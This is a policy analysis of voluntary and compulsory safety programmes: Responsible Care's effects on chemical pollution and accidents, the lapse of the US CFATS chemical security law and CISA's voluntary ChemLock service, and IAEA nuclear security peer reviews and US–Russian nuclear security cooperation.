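Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought the question was still open. They objected that the earlier study inferred changes in plant size from a production figure that companies reported very unreliably. A plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. They gathered employment data for 2,735 plants belonging to 1,523 companies and looked for a better way to deal with self-selection.

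The study used reasons for joining that had nothing to do with the plant being examined, which economists call instruments. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow has then already paid for part of what the code requires, so it becomes more likely to join. Its Louisiana plant enters the programme with the rest of the company, although nothing there has changed. If Responsible Care works, plants that entered for outside reasons like this should become cleaner than similar plants that stayed out.

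Companies with a single plant have no other plants, in New Jersey or elsewhere, on which to base an instrument. For the full sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger instead used a company's past membership, whether it had belonged before the code existed, and how common membership was in its line of business. These instruments are easier to doubt, because long-standing members may differ from other companies in lasting ways that also affect pollution. Their tests found no sign of a problem, but they acknowledge that no test can prove an instrument valid. The results were similar for companies with several plants, for which they could use both these instruments and those based on other plants.

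In a simple comparison adjusted for recorded differences, members emitted about 24% more air pollution per employee than non-members. With the instruments, the gap shrank to about 5% and was no longer distinguishable from zero, with a 95% range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. Most of the original gap therefore seems to have come from the kinds of companies that joined.

That range is less decisive than it looks because it covers the effect in a single year, given the plant's pollution the year before. In the model, about nine-tenths of a plant's pollution level carries over to the next year, so even a 2% reduction, repeated every year, could build up to nearly 20%. But a version that left out the previous year's pollution and compared each plant with itself over time gave an estimated increase of 11%, also statistically insignificant. None of the versions gives much evidence that the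 programme reduced pollution.

Some versions of the analysis suggest that Responsible Care made matters worse. When Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated the effect separately for different years, they found that membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7% in 1990–95, and by 9% in both 1990–92 and 1999–2001. These estimates are significant only at the 10% level, a threshold that gives a false positive one time in ten when there is no effect. The version they published in 2013 was more negative. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, summarise it as finding that membership led to worse environmental performance.

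### Why the raw trend misleads

The raw figures seem much more favourable to Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger report that between 1990 and 2000, air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year at members' plants and by 2.6% a year elsewhere.

But members had more pollution to cut. Over the whole period, their plants averaged about three times as much toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee as non-members' plants. If members started at 300 and non-members at 100, and both followed the raw trends for ten years, members would end at about 85 and non-members at about 77. Members would still pollute more, despite their larger percentage cut. Plants that start high can often cut pollution more cheaply, and federal rules were forcing many of them to install better controls on hazardous air pollutants. The useful comparison is with equally dirty plants outside the programme, and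 members did no better than those plants.

Pollution per employee varied widely, with a standard deviation about ten times the mean, so a few very dirty plants could also bring the members' average down by installing new equipment while the typical member changed little. This may be why King and Lenox, who measured each company's percentage change separately, found almost no correlation between membership and improvement.

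The programme may still have helped some of the worst plants. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated a more favourable effect for plants that had polluted heavily the year before, and they suggest that advice or pressure from other members may have helped. But membership clearly reduced pollution in only 77 of the members' yearly plant records and clearly raised it in 2,459.

Moral hazard could explain the increases. A company that can point to its membership has less to fear from critics, so it may put off an expensive improvement. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after Responsible Care began. That protection could also have weakened the pressure on each company to improve. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention another possibility, that regulators watched members less closely. Their study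 was not designed to test which explanation was right, and the evidence that members slackened is weaker than the evidence that they failed to improve faster.

### Fewer accidents, at least at first

Responsible Care was also concerned with accidents like the one at Bhopal, and the same two economists found a far more favourable result in a separate study of accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, examined 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 members' plants, a reduction of 69%. The data cover accidents that killed at least one worker or put three or more in hospital.

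Members had more accidents than non-members. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, as presented by its authors, reports yearly rates of 1.59 accidents per 100 plants for members and 1.12 for non-members. The programme appears to help only when the members' rate is compared with an estimate of what it would have been without the programme. That estimate is 4.31, nearly four times the non-members' rate. Members ran larger plants in dirtier lines of business, but that is a big gap for those differences to explain, and the result again passes only the looser test of significance.

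Matching members' plants with similar plants outside the programme instead lowered the estimated benefit to 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 30% of the rate members would otherwise have had. This smaller figure seems safer to rely on, despite the usual limits of matching. Either figure would count in favour of voluntary programmes, because the members were the more accident-prone group and the programme apparently made them safer.

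If both studies are right, the same code reduced accidents but not pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point to costs as the reason. An accident brings liability and higher insurance premiums, and managers can prevent many accidents by paying closer attention. Cutting emissions usually requires new equipment, and at the time companies often gained nothing from it because many of the pollutants were unregulated. Chief executives also had to sign the safety reports and answer to one another at regional meetings. On this account, informal pressure can work when it pushes companies towards something already in their financial interest.

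The improvement may not have lasted. Li and colleagues applied a similar method to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant effect of membership on accidents. They suggest that the benefit was limited to the early years and early members, or that the rest of the industry had caught up.

### What outside certification added

In 2002 the association decided to make outside certification compulsory. Terry Yosie, the vice president in charge of Responsible Care, told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the programme had changed significantly that year and was taking Lenox's research seriously. The requirement took effect in 2005. Every member had to complete a first round of certification by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

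If the lack of outside checks was the problem, members should have improved more than non-members after those checks began in 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period.

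An earlier draft of the pollution study found that members' emissions fell by more than those of other companies once certification began. Li and colleagues cited that draft in 2014 to argue that certification helps in areas where a programme has been failing and adds little where it already works. The published study no longer supports the first claim.

The accident result is less conclusive because serious accidents are rare. The 2014 version of the study covered 1,460 plants over 16 years and recorded only 150 accidents, about 37% of them at members' plants. With so few accidents, the study could have detected only a large effect from certification. The researchers also had to guess some companies' status between 2002 and 2004, because the association refused to give them its membership records.

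Certification may have done little because, like the earlier voluntary reviews, it concerned management systems. A company can have an orderly procedure for setting targets and still set easy ones. The consequences of failing also matter, and the chemical distributors, who buy from the manufacturers and sell to users, were stricter about these. Nash reports that their association expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to submit their policies for review, and later removed nine more for refusing an on-site audit.

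Expulsion makes a membership list more trustworthy, but it leaves the expelled companies outside the programme. The distributors' association would not say whom it had expelled, so neighbours and local officials could not respond. Expulsion did have some commercial force, because manufacturers were checking their distributors and could switch to others. Nash describes a study of 16 medium-sized manufacturers in Responsible Care, all of which had begun auditing the safety of their chemical carriers. A few had stopped using distributors that fell short. Some of the manufacturers admitted that the code had hardly changed what they did in their own plants.

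### What pollution can show about security

The association adopted a separate security code in 2002, but these studies did not measure security, and emissions are a poor proxy for it. Emissions data record what escapes from a plant, whereas a thief or saboteur is interested in what is still in the tanks. A plant that releases almost nothing may store a large amount of toxic gas behind a broken fence.

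The pollution studies are more useful as evidence of how companies behaved when a code called for expensive measures, let them assess themselves and set no penalty for failure. Whether companies would treat security the same way depends partly on who bears the loss. Sabotage resembles an accident because it can destroy the owner's plant and kill its workers, so a code might encourage precautions that are already in the owner's interest. Theft is more like pollution because most of the harm falls on other people, as it would if caesium were stolen from a hospital. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's reasoning implies that a voluntary code would do less to prevent theft than sabotage.

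King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law required both members and non-members to report their emissions, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. There is no comparable public register of security weaknesses such as weak locks and unguarded gates, so researchers would find it much harder to tell whether members of a security programme were failing to improve.

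## High-risk sites that no one has identified: chemical security in the United States

The American Chemistry Council's security code applied only to its members. According to GAO's *Homeland Security* (2003), those members owned or operated about 1,000 (7%) of the about 15,000 American sites that produced, used or stored large amounts of especially dangerous chemicals.

From 2007, a federal programme required most such sites to report their chemicals and the riskiest to meet security standards. The programme's legal authority expired in July 2023, leaving mainly a free service for sites that ask for help.

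### Industry codes before 2007

The government could count the 15,000 sites because the Clean Air Act required any site with more than a threshold amount of any of 140 toxic or flammable chemicals to send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a plan for preventing and handling accidental releases. No federal law explicitly required these sites to guard against attack. GAO reported in 2006 that DHS had limited authority over security at chemical plants and relied mainly on the industry's voluntary efforts.

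The council's code required members to rank their sites by risk, look for weaknesses and fix them. An outsider, such as an insurer or a local police officer, then confirmed that each site had made the improvements it had planned, but did not have to judge whether the plan was adequate. Other associations asked for less. The Fertilizer Institute encouraged its members to assess their weaknesses, and the association for ammonia refrigeration issued guidelines.

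Even if every chemical manufacturer had adopted the code, it would not have covered most of the hazard. Manufacturers ran only 18% of the tanks and other processes that held more than the threshold amounts. Farms and their suppliers had 31%, water and sewage works 18%, energy companies 15% and the food industry 11%.

The code could still have covered well over 7% of the risk. At about 700 sites, a worst-case release of toxic gas could have reached at least 100,000 people, and the council's 1,000 sites might in principle have included all 700. But an EPA official told GAO that the largest quantities of the most dangerous chemicals were at sites that used chemicals rather than made them.

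GAO also had trouble getting access to sites. Its auditors picked 27 manufacturing sites in the highest-risk tier and gave the list to the council, which found eight willing to host a visit. GAO did not record whether the other 19 refused or failed to reply. The members' sites the auditors visited were carrying out the code on schedule, but those sites had all agreed to a visit. Industry officials worried about companies outside the council, especially small ones. The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the EPA said that voluntary efforts alone were not enough.

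### How reports became a list of high-risk sites

In 2006, Congress told DHS to regulate high-risk chemical sites, and the department set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) the following year. This was the compulsory programme whose risk ranking GAO criticised in 2013. It listed 322 chemicals that an attacker might release, steal or sabotage, and set a threshold for each. A site that reached any threshold had to complete an online questionnaire called the Top-Screen, giving its location and the chemicals and quantities it held.

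DHS used the answers to decide whether a site was high-risk and, if so, which of four tiers it belonged in. According to GAO, the department had assessed 29,195 sites with its latest method by February 2018 and classed 3,500 of them, or 12%, as high-risk. In 2023 about 3,200 sites were classed as high-risk, or 7% of the roughly 45,000 American sites that DHS estimated had hazardous chemicals.

A high-risk site then had to assess its weaknesses and write a security plan that met 18 standards on matters such as fences, access, computer systems and background checks. The standards specified the results required, and the site chose how to achieve them. An inspector visited before DHS approved the plan, and inspectors were supposed to return every two years to check that the site was following it. If it was not, DHS could order corrections and impose fines.

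DHS was slow to review security plans and inspect sites. In April 2013, GAO estimated that DHS would need another seven to nine years to review the roughly 3,120 plans awaiting review, but DHS had cleared the backlog by the end of 2016. By April 2015, it had inspected only 83 sites for compliance, and nearly half of them were not fully following their plans. DHS fined none of them because officials thought working with the sites was more productive.

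Enforcement remained light. By May 2018, DHS had carried out 3,553 compliance inspections and ordered corrections at two sites. It had also issued five other orders since the 2015 fiscal year, with penalties of less than $39,000 in total. Most sites seem to have fixed problems without a formal order, although the possibility of one may have helped. In practice, the law mainly required sites to report what they held and let inspectors in.

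GAO found in 2018 that DHS did not measure how much its inspections had reduced the sites' vulnerability to attack, so it is unclear how much safer the sites became.

### What the compulsory programme missed

On 17 April 2013, a fire at a fertiliser store in the town of West, Texas, set off about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people and injured more than 260, according to the Chemical Safety Board (2016), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. The store also held large amounts of ammonia. It had not registered with CFATS, and DHS did not know it existed. Members of Congress complained about this at a hearing (House Committee on Homeland Security, *West Fertilizer, Off the Grid*, 2014).

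Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, had drafted the original legislation. He explained that owners had to learn of their duty to report from the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Large companies had staff to read it, and national associations could tell their members. Thompson was more worried about small sites that belonged to no association, of which he thought there might be thousands or even tens of thousands.

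The owners' accounts suggest that many had never heard of the rules or did not understand them. In the Texas Observer's *State Agencies Meet Resistance in Policing Fertilizer Industry*, the head of a Texas farm-supply association described a surge of calls from operators after the explosion. Many had not registered with DHS, and others had not filed required reports in years, or ever. The Top-Screen was an online form, and some operators did not own a computer.

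Refusal was a smaller problem. After the explosion, the Texas fire marshal offered voluntary inspections to sites that stored ammonium nitrate, because the state had no fire code that let him require them. His office identified 153 such sites. At the time of the *Observer*'s report, it had inspected 62, and five had refused. The refusal rate was therefore between 3.3%, if he had asked all 153, and 7.5%, if he had asked only the 67 that had accepted or refused. The explosion had just killed 15 people, which probably made owners more cooperative than usual, and, as with the hospitals, those not yet asked may have been less willing. Even so, most owners accepted an inspection once an official had found them and offered one.

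In May 2014, GAO found that more than 1,300 sites had reported ammonium nitrate to DHS, but records from Texas and Alabama showed other sites that had not. Some of these were not required to report under CFATS, but others may have failed to comply. DHS then compared its list with those of the EPA and several states. By July 2015 it had found about 1,000 more sites, holding various chemicals, that should have reported. DHS later found that 12% of the sites it assessed were high-risk. If the same share applied to these 1,000 sites, the department had been missing about 120 high-risk sites.

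That number leaves out any site that was on none of the lists. Comparing lists can give a rough estimate of their number. Suppose 900 sites have reported to a federal agency, 500 have reported to a state, and 400 appear on both lists. The federal list then includes 80% of the sites the state knows about. If it also includes 80% of all sites, there are 900 ÷ 0.8 = 1,125 in total. The two lists together name 1,000, so about 125 are on neither. The true number is probably higher, because an owner who ignores one form is more likely to ignore the other.

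Government agencies can find and count missing sites this way only because other laws require sites to report. DHS found its 1,000 missing sites in records that the EPA and the states had collected for their own purposes. GAO had similarly used the EPA's register in 2003 to work out that the council's code covered 7% of sites.

A site could also report and still end up in the wrong tier. Until 2016, sites with toxic gases calculated for themselves how far a dangerous cloud could spread. GAO checked a random sample of 475 sites in 2015 and estimated that about 4,200 of the 36,811 that had filed a Top-Screen had given the wrong distance (95% confidence interval about 2,800 to 5,800). Because area grows with the square of the radius, a site that gives one mile instead of two reports a quarter of the true area and, if people live evenly around it, a quarter of the people at risk. DHS took over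 the calculation in October 2016. It also rechecked the sites that had reported toxic gases and found 158 that could cause the greatest harm.

Finally, the law exempted some sites, including public water systems, sewage works, many port facilities, and sites under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or the defence and energy departments. DHS also indefinitely extended the deadline for farms, golf courses and similar places. The exempt water and sewage works had run 18% of the hazardous processes on the EPA's register in 2003. A separate 2002 law did require the larger water systems to assess their vulnerability to attack.

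### Why the law lapsed

Congress had to renew CFATS every few years. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two more years, but an objection in the Senate blocked the bill, and the authority expired on 28 July. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) records the arguments of Senator Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, who said that CFATS "places a burden on business" and that compliance was so expensive and cumbersome that it kept new companies out of the industry. He also said that GAO had found that much of the programme duplicated other agencies' work.

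In 2021, GAO compared CFATS with eight other federal programmes and found that six had some overlapping requirements, which affected only certain sites. It also found possible gaps caused by the exemptions. Overlap is a good reason for agencies to accept each other's paperwork, but a weaker reason to end a programme that also covered sites with no other security regulator.

Paul's point about cost is harder to judge. DHS received about $911 million for CFATS between 2007 and 2018, or roughly $22,000 a year for each of the 3,500 high-risk sites on the 2018 list. That figure excludes what companies spent on plans, guards and fences, which was Paul's concern. Because DHS had not measured the reduction in vulnerability, supporters could not easily show that the expense was worthwhile. But after the programme lapsed, companies told the government that the lapse posed a significant risk to their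 industry.

The burden was also very uneven. Most sites that reported never had to write a security plan or receive an inspector, because DHS did not class them as high-risk. All these duties ended together, although Congress could have ended the plans and inspections to save companies money and kept the duty to report, which would have cost most sites comparatively little.

### What CISA lost with the law

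When CFATS lapsed, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that ran it, already had a voluntary service called ChemLock. CISA had announced in 2020 that it would offer its expertise to sites that CFATS did not cover, and it launched ChemLock for "a new set of chemical facility partners" (CISA, 2021). Any site with dangerous chemicals can ask for free guidance, training, exercises or an assessment by an inspector. After the lapse, CISA expanded ChemLock and opened it to former CFATS sites too.

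Kelly Murray, who ran CISA's chemical security work, wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (2023) that ChemLock was "in no way a replacement for CFATS". CISA could now visit only sites that asked, whereas its inspectors had been making about 160 visits a month, enough to see each high-risk site every 20 months. They found security gaps on more than a third of those visits. These sites had been subject to compulsory standards for years, so sites that had never been inspected may well have had more gaps.

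CISA could also no longer track where the chemicals were. Murray estimated that at least 200 new sites had acquired dangerous chemicals in the four months since the lapse. If that rate continued, the total would have reached about 1,850 by September 2026. She did not say how many of the new sites would have counted as high-risk. If 7% did, the same share as for all chemical sites, CISA would by then be unaware of about 130 high-risk sites. If she meant that all of them did, it would be unaware of about 1,850, more than half the number on the old list of 3,200.

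Three years after the lapse, CISA officials told GAO that the agency still had no way to collect the information it would need to identify high-risk sites (*Chemical Security*, September 2026). It could not require a site to assess its own security or fix a known weakness. CISA still had the names of the sites on the list in July 2023, but it no longer kept its other CFATS data in a form that GAO could readily use. Registers kept under other laws could fill only part of the gap. GAO found in 2018 that the main requirement to report chemicals to state and local officials might leave out more than 200 CFATS chemicals.

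The lapse also ended the vetting of about 500,000 people who worked at high-risk sites or wanted to enter them unescorted. CISA had been checking their names against the government's terrorist watchlist, which companies cannot see. It had found 13 matches since 2015, or about one for every 38,000 people. Murray wrote that sites had hired or admitted about 36,000 people without a check in the first four months of the lapse, and that CISA would probably have found a match among them. The overall rate supports her claim, since it implies about a 60% chance of at least one match. However, someone on the watchlist may never have planned an attack.

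No one has shown that security got worse after the lapse at sites already identified as high-risk. CISA told GAO in June 2026 that it had not assessed the effects. Owners may have kept the fences and cameras they had already paid for, but the Congressional Research Service pointed out in 2023 that such equipment also needs trained staff, and that owners were free to stop paying them.

### The effect of the staff cuts

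CISA later lost most of its chemical security staff as well. In September 2025 it had 52 people actively working on chemical security, down from 214 a year earlier. The agency then cut most of ChemLock's on-site assessments and stopped sending inspectors to support individual sites. Company representatives told GAO that they no longer knew whom to call.

Voluntary participation explains only part of this. In September 2024, 14 months after its legal powers lapsed, CISA still had 96% of its authorised chemical security staff. Anything it could no longer do during those months was therefore the result of losing those powers.

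| What ended or shrank | When | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report dangerous chemicals | July 2023 | Law expired |
| Compulsory plans, inspections and orders | July 2023 | Law expired |
| Checks against the terrorist watchlist | July 2023 | Law expired |
| Most on-site ChemLock assessments | 2025 | Staff cuts |
| Inspectors' support for individual sites | 2025 | Staff cuts |

The lapse of CFATS probably made the cuts easier to justify. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *Reader Comment* (2026), the Trump administration's budget proposal for the 2026 fiscal year cited the lapse as a reason to cut $40 million and 178 posts and to abolish ChemLock. ChemLock was still running in reduced form when GAO reported. Government-wide offers of paid resignation, which were unrelated to chemicals, also reduced the staff.

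The 14 months when CISA had nearly all its staff but no legal powers were the fairest test of a voluntary service. Judging the service requires knowing how many of the 3,200 former CFATS sites asked for an assessment and how those sites compared with the rest, but no such figures appear to be public. GAO's report gives no count of ChemLock's users before or after the cuts, so nobody outside the agency can calculate what share of the sites, or of the risk, the service reached.

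### Which sites would volunteer

The evidence about vetting is better and more favourable to voluntary programmes. GAO interviewed representatives of the industry's coordinating council, three trade associations and six companies, and all of them considered the loss of vetting the biggest problem for high-risk sites since the lapse. CISA officials said that a voluntary vetting service could attract far more sites than the 3,200 that had been under CFATS.

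Both views fit the joining model. Vetting gives a company something it cannot buy elsewhere and does not require it to reveal a site's security weaknesses, so the benefit does not shrink as those weaknesses grow. Vetting was also cheap for the government. CISA had spent about $500,000 a year on it, or roughly a dollar for each person in its records.

Companies valued some other parts of CFATS too. From 2015, Congress allowed sites in the two lower tiers to choose a faster route to approval, but only 18 of the 3,152 eligible sites had used it by June 2018. DHS officials suggested this was partly because the faster route skipped the inspection before approval, which gave sites useful advice. However, most eligible sites had already submitted an ordinary plan. Companies also told GAO that they felt able to discuss their weaknesses with CISA staff without fear of punishment. The NNSA had doubted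 that hospitals would be so open with a regulator, but CISA was a regulator that rarely punished anyone.

But GAO chose these companies from CISA's list of high-risk sites, and only from those willing to meet its auditors. Unlike the fertiliser store at West, they already knew the agency and had years of experience with its rules. When the officials talked about numbers, they were also warning that a voluntary service might be hard to budget for, and they did not claim to have measured the demand. Even if 10,000 sites signed up for vetting, CISA might learn little about their chemicals or locks, and it would learn nothing about owners who had never heard of it.

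GAO recommended that CISA set up voluntary vetting and ask Congress for new powers if it needed them. DHS rejected the recommendation in August 2026, citing the legal, privacy and resource problems of handling so much personal information. It argued that its existing help for chemical sites, including ChemLock, was sufficient.

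## States that choose what outsiders may see: nuclear security reviews and assistance

The states with the material for a nuclear weapon are few and well known, unlike fertiliser stores, which can escape official notice. Most of these states cooperate with other countries on security in some way. But each state decides which buildings foreigners may enter, so it can take an active part in a programme and still prevent outsiders from seeing its most dangerous material.

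A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium (HEU), which is at least 20% uranium-235, or plutonium separated from spent reactor fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert such material to make them. It has no similar power to inspect the guards and fences that protect the material. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Review 2025*, responsibility for nuclear security within a state "rests entirely with that State".

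### How a review mission works

The agency can offer advice, mainly through its International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS). The IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS)* describes the procedure. A state requests a mission and chooses from five modules: national law and regulation, nuclear facilities, transport, radioactive sources, and computer security. The IAEA proposes a team of foreign experts, and the host confirms it. For about two weeks, the team interviews officials, visits sites and compares what it sees with international conventions and the agency's guidance. About two months later, the host receives a confidential report with recommendations. It may ask for help carrying them out, or for a follow-up mission three or four years later, but it does not have to do either.

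IPPAS is a peer review in the strict sense. *International Nuclear Security Peer Reviews* (Nilsson, Bernhard and Jorant, 2016) quotes the IPPAS guidelines, which state that a mission is "not a regulatory inspection or an audit against set codes and standards". The host also has a say in who leads the team and what it looks at, since the prerequisites listed in the IAEA's *Peer Review Service* include agreed terms of reference and a "country-accepted Team Leader".

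The host also controls publication. Nilsson and colleagues report that the IAEA gives mission reports its highest level of confidentiality, and that its press releases usually include the dates and the team leader's name but none of the findings. By 2016 the Netherlands, Hungary and Canada had published their results on national regulation. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026*, an annual survey of nuclear policy, adds Australia, Finland, Japan, Sweden and Switzerland. None of these eight states has nuclear weapons.

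IPPAS began in 1995, after a series of nuclear smuggling cases. By September 2023, 60 states had hosted 100 missions, so about 40 were return visits. Finland has hosted three, and the Netherlands received its fifth in 2023. The 103rd mission took place in the United States in early 2024. Missions to Japan and Romania later that year and to Bangladesh and Kenya in 2025 brought the total to at least 107.

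The IAEA runs few review missions, so a state that has never hosted one has not necessarily refused. Nilsson and colleagues estimated that regular reviews of all the states that needed them would take about 20 missions a year, but the IAEA had averaged 3.6 a year since 1996. It then conducted 29 missions between October 2016 and March 2024, still only about 3.9 a year.

Many of the newer hosts have little material that could be used in a nuclear weapon. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024) welcomed first missions to Nigeria, Kuwait and Zambia as a sign that the service was expanding in the "Global South". According to the IAEA's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security Through IPPAS Missions* (2025), the teams visited cancer hospitals in Zambia and Kuwait, and a non-nuclear power station in Rwanda that uses radioactive sources for measurement. These visits have a purpose,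 because such sources could be used in a dirty bomb. But of the twelve states known to have hosted missions between 2023 and 2025, only the United States and Japan hold large stocks of weapons-usable material.

### What the largest holders have opened

The world has about 1,820 tonnes of HEU and separated plutonium, enough for roughly 113,600 nuclear weapons, according to estimates in the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace survey. The table shows each state's combined holdings of the two materials and the missions it has hosted. "Military" includes plutonium a state keeps for possible use in weapons.

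| State | Stock (tonnes) | Military share | IPPAS missions on public record | Sites visited, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 870.9 | 87% | None | – |
| United States | 568.6 | 86% | 2013, 2024 | Research reactor; critical-experiments facility at Sandia |
| United Kingdom | 142.5 | 18% | 2011, 2016 | Sellafield; Barrow port |
| France | 135.6 | 23% | 2011, 2018 | Uranium enrichment plant |
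| Japan | 44.4 (plutonium only) | 0% | 2015, 2024 | Nuclear power station |
| China | 16.9 | Nearly 100% | 2017 | Nuclear power station |
| India | 16.7 | 98% | None | – |
| Pakistan | 5.9 | 100% | None | – |
| Israel | 1.2 | 98% | None | – |
| North Korea | 0.7 | 100% | None | – |

The list of missions may be incomplete, and a state could have hosted one without publicising it. NTI's 2023 index credited the United Kingdom with a recent peer review, which suggests that it has hosted at least one mission since 2016. The evidence that Russia has not hosted one is somewhat better, at least for the early years. In October 2016, Nilsson and colleagues counted three of the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers among the hosts and named China as the fourth to apply, so Russia was the only one that had neither hosted a mission nor applied for one.

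The record is respectable if measured by enrolment alone. The five hosts in the table own 908 tonnes, half of the world's total. Russia owns nearly all of the other half, and without it the hosts own 97% of the material in the table.

Enrolment covers much less material once military stocks are excluded. About 95% of the world's HEU is for military use, as is about 74% of HEU and plutonium together. IPPAS teams judge a state mainly against the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and its 2005 amendment, which do not apply to material in military use. The five hosts hold 346 tonnes of civil material, so even if the teams had examined every civil store there, they would have covered only 19% of the world's weapons-usable material.

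They visited far fewer places than that. In China, the team went to the Fangjiashan power plant (IAEA, 2017). In France, the follow-up team went to Georges Besse II, which enriches uranium for power stations (IAEA, 2018). Plants like these handle uranium that is not enriched enough for a bomb. Outside advice may well make sabotage there less likely, but the visits don't directly show how well either state protects its weapons material.

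Japan owns 44.4 tonnes of plutonium, but 35.8 tonnes are overseas, so a mission to Japan could review the protection of at most 8.6 tonnes.

Sellafield is the clearest exception. The UK government's *National Progress Report* (2016) calls it the country's largest civil nuclear site, and it holds nearly all of the 117 tonnes of British civil plutonium. The government invited foreign reviewers to this site, its most sensitive civil one, when it could have sent them to a power station. If the team examined the plutonium stores fully, that one visit covered about 6% of the world's weapons-usable material. Outsiders cannot tell whether it did. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *IAEA International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) missions* explains that the mission's report is "highly confidential" and addressed to the government.

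The United States has also let reviewers see somewhat more than the minimum. The 2013 team visited a research reactor in Maryland that runs on HEU. In 2024, nine experts reviewed a facility (IAEA, 2024) at Sandia National Laboratories, which does much of the engineering for American nuclear weapons. The facility itself is used for physics experiments and safety training. No IPPAS team is known to have visited the plants where the country stores weapons uranium or takes warheads apart.

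The table largely supports the view that the most sensitive material gets the least outside review. This is due more to the division between civil and military uses than to states hiding their worst civil sites.

The quantity of material is only a rough guide to risk. Military stores usually have more guards than civil ones, so their share of the risk may well be smaller than their share of the material, but it would be unwise to assume it is negligible. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee and reached the wall of the building that stores the country's weapons uranium.

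Tonnage is also a misleading measure of risk for small holders. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 as roughly enough to make a bomb. Pakistan has only 0.3% of the world's weapons-usable material, but its HEU amounts to about 200 times that 25 kg. A single successful theft could supply enough for a bomb whether the stockpile is five tonnes or five hundred. If we count states instead of tonnes, four of the nine nuclear-armed countries have hosted a publicly known mission.

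### The help Russia accepted

Russia has let foreigners much closer to its weapons material than the table suggests, but under a different kind of programme. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia had a huge stock of weapons-usable material, guards who sometimes went unpaid and no reliable inventory. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, who worked at the Luch plant near Moscow, smuggled out about 1.5 kg of HEU a little at a time, and the police caught him by chance. The following year, thieves took submarine fuel containing several kilograms of HEU from a naval store near Murmansk. Most Western governments would have ranked Russia highest for consequence, vulnerability and threat.

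Russia accepted extensive American help with nuclear security. In 1991 Congress passed a law sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar that let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. The Department of Energy later started a separate programme for nuclear material. Its teams worked with Russian staff to brick up windows, put radiation detectors at exits, install fences and cameras, and replace paper ledgers with computerised inventories. Over two decades the two departments spent billions of dollars and gained entry to closed cities that Soviet maps had not shown.

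Money was the most obvious reason Russia accepted American help. The Russian government could not pay its nuclear workers on time, let alone buy modern alarms, and the Americans covered most of the cost. Both governments also feared that a bomb would be stolen, and Russia, which was fighting Chechen separatists, had as much reason to worry as the United States. After gunmen seized a school in Beslan in 2004, Presidents Bush and Putin agreed to speed up the work and finish most of it by the end of 2008. It probably helped that scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories had begun working together in the early 1990s, before their governments had settled many of the rules.

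This is the strongest counterexample to the claim that voluntary programmes miss the highest-risk holders. The most worrying holder took part for about twenty years and let American contractors change its buildings.

Part of Russia's weapons complex remained closed. In a 2003 report, *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, GAO found that the Department of Energy had helped protect somewhat more than a third of the roughly 600 tonnes of Russian material outside warheads. Most of the rest was in the weapons complex, where Russia had not let American teams into many of the buildings. The Americans wanted to see what they were paying for, but Russian officials feared that this access would also reveal how Russia made its weapons.

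Access improved after that, but not everywhere. Harvard researcher Matthew Bunn, who tracked the work in his *Securing the Bomb* reports, found that by the end of the decade the two sides had completed most of the upgrades they had agreed on. The agreement had never included Russia's two remaining plants for assembling and dismantling warheads, which handled large amounts of weapons material. Russia did not want Americans there under any circumstances.

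In the joining model, exposure harms a holder more when it has more weaknesses to reveal. For a weapons plant, the harm depends mostly on its secrets, and a perfectly guarded plant has as many of these as a badly guarded one. A plant's refusal to admit outsiders is therefore poor evidence that its security is bad. For the same reason, paying for repairs, which could draw in badly protected sites, had much less effect on the most secret ones. At some sensitive sites, the two sides compromised by having Russian staff document the finished work with photographs and video. This gave the Americans some assurance about the equipment without showing them the rest of the building, although it required more trust than a visit.

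The cooperation weakened as oil revenue made Russia less dependent on foreign money and its officials came to resent being treated as recipients of aid. In June 2013 the agreement behind the Pentagon's work expired, and a narrower one replaced it. Relations collapsed after Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, and Congress turned against further spending. In December 2014 Russian officials told the Americans that Russia would look after its own material and end nearly all the joint work at its sites.

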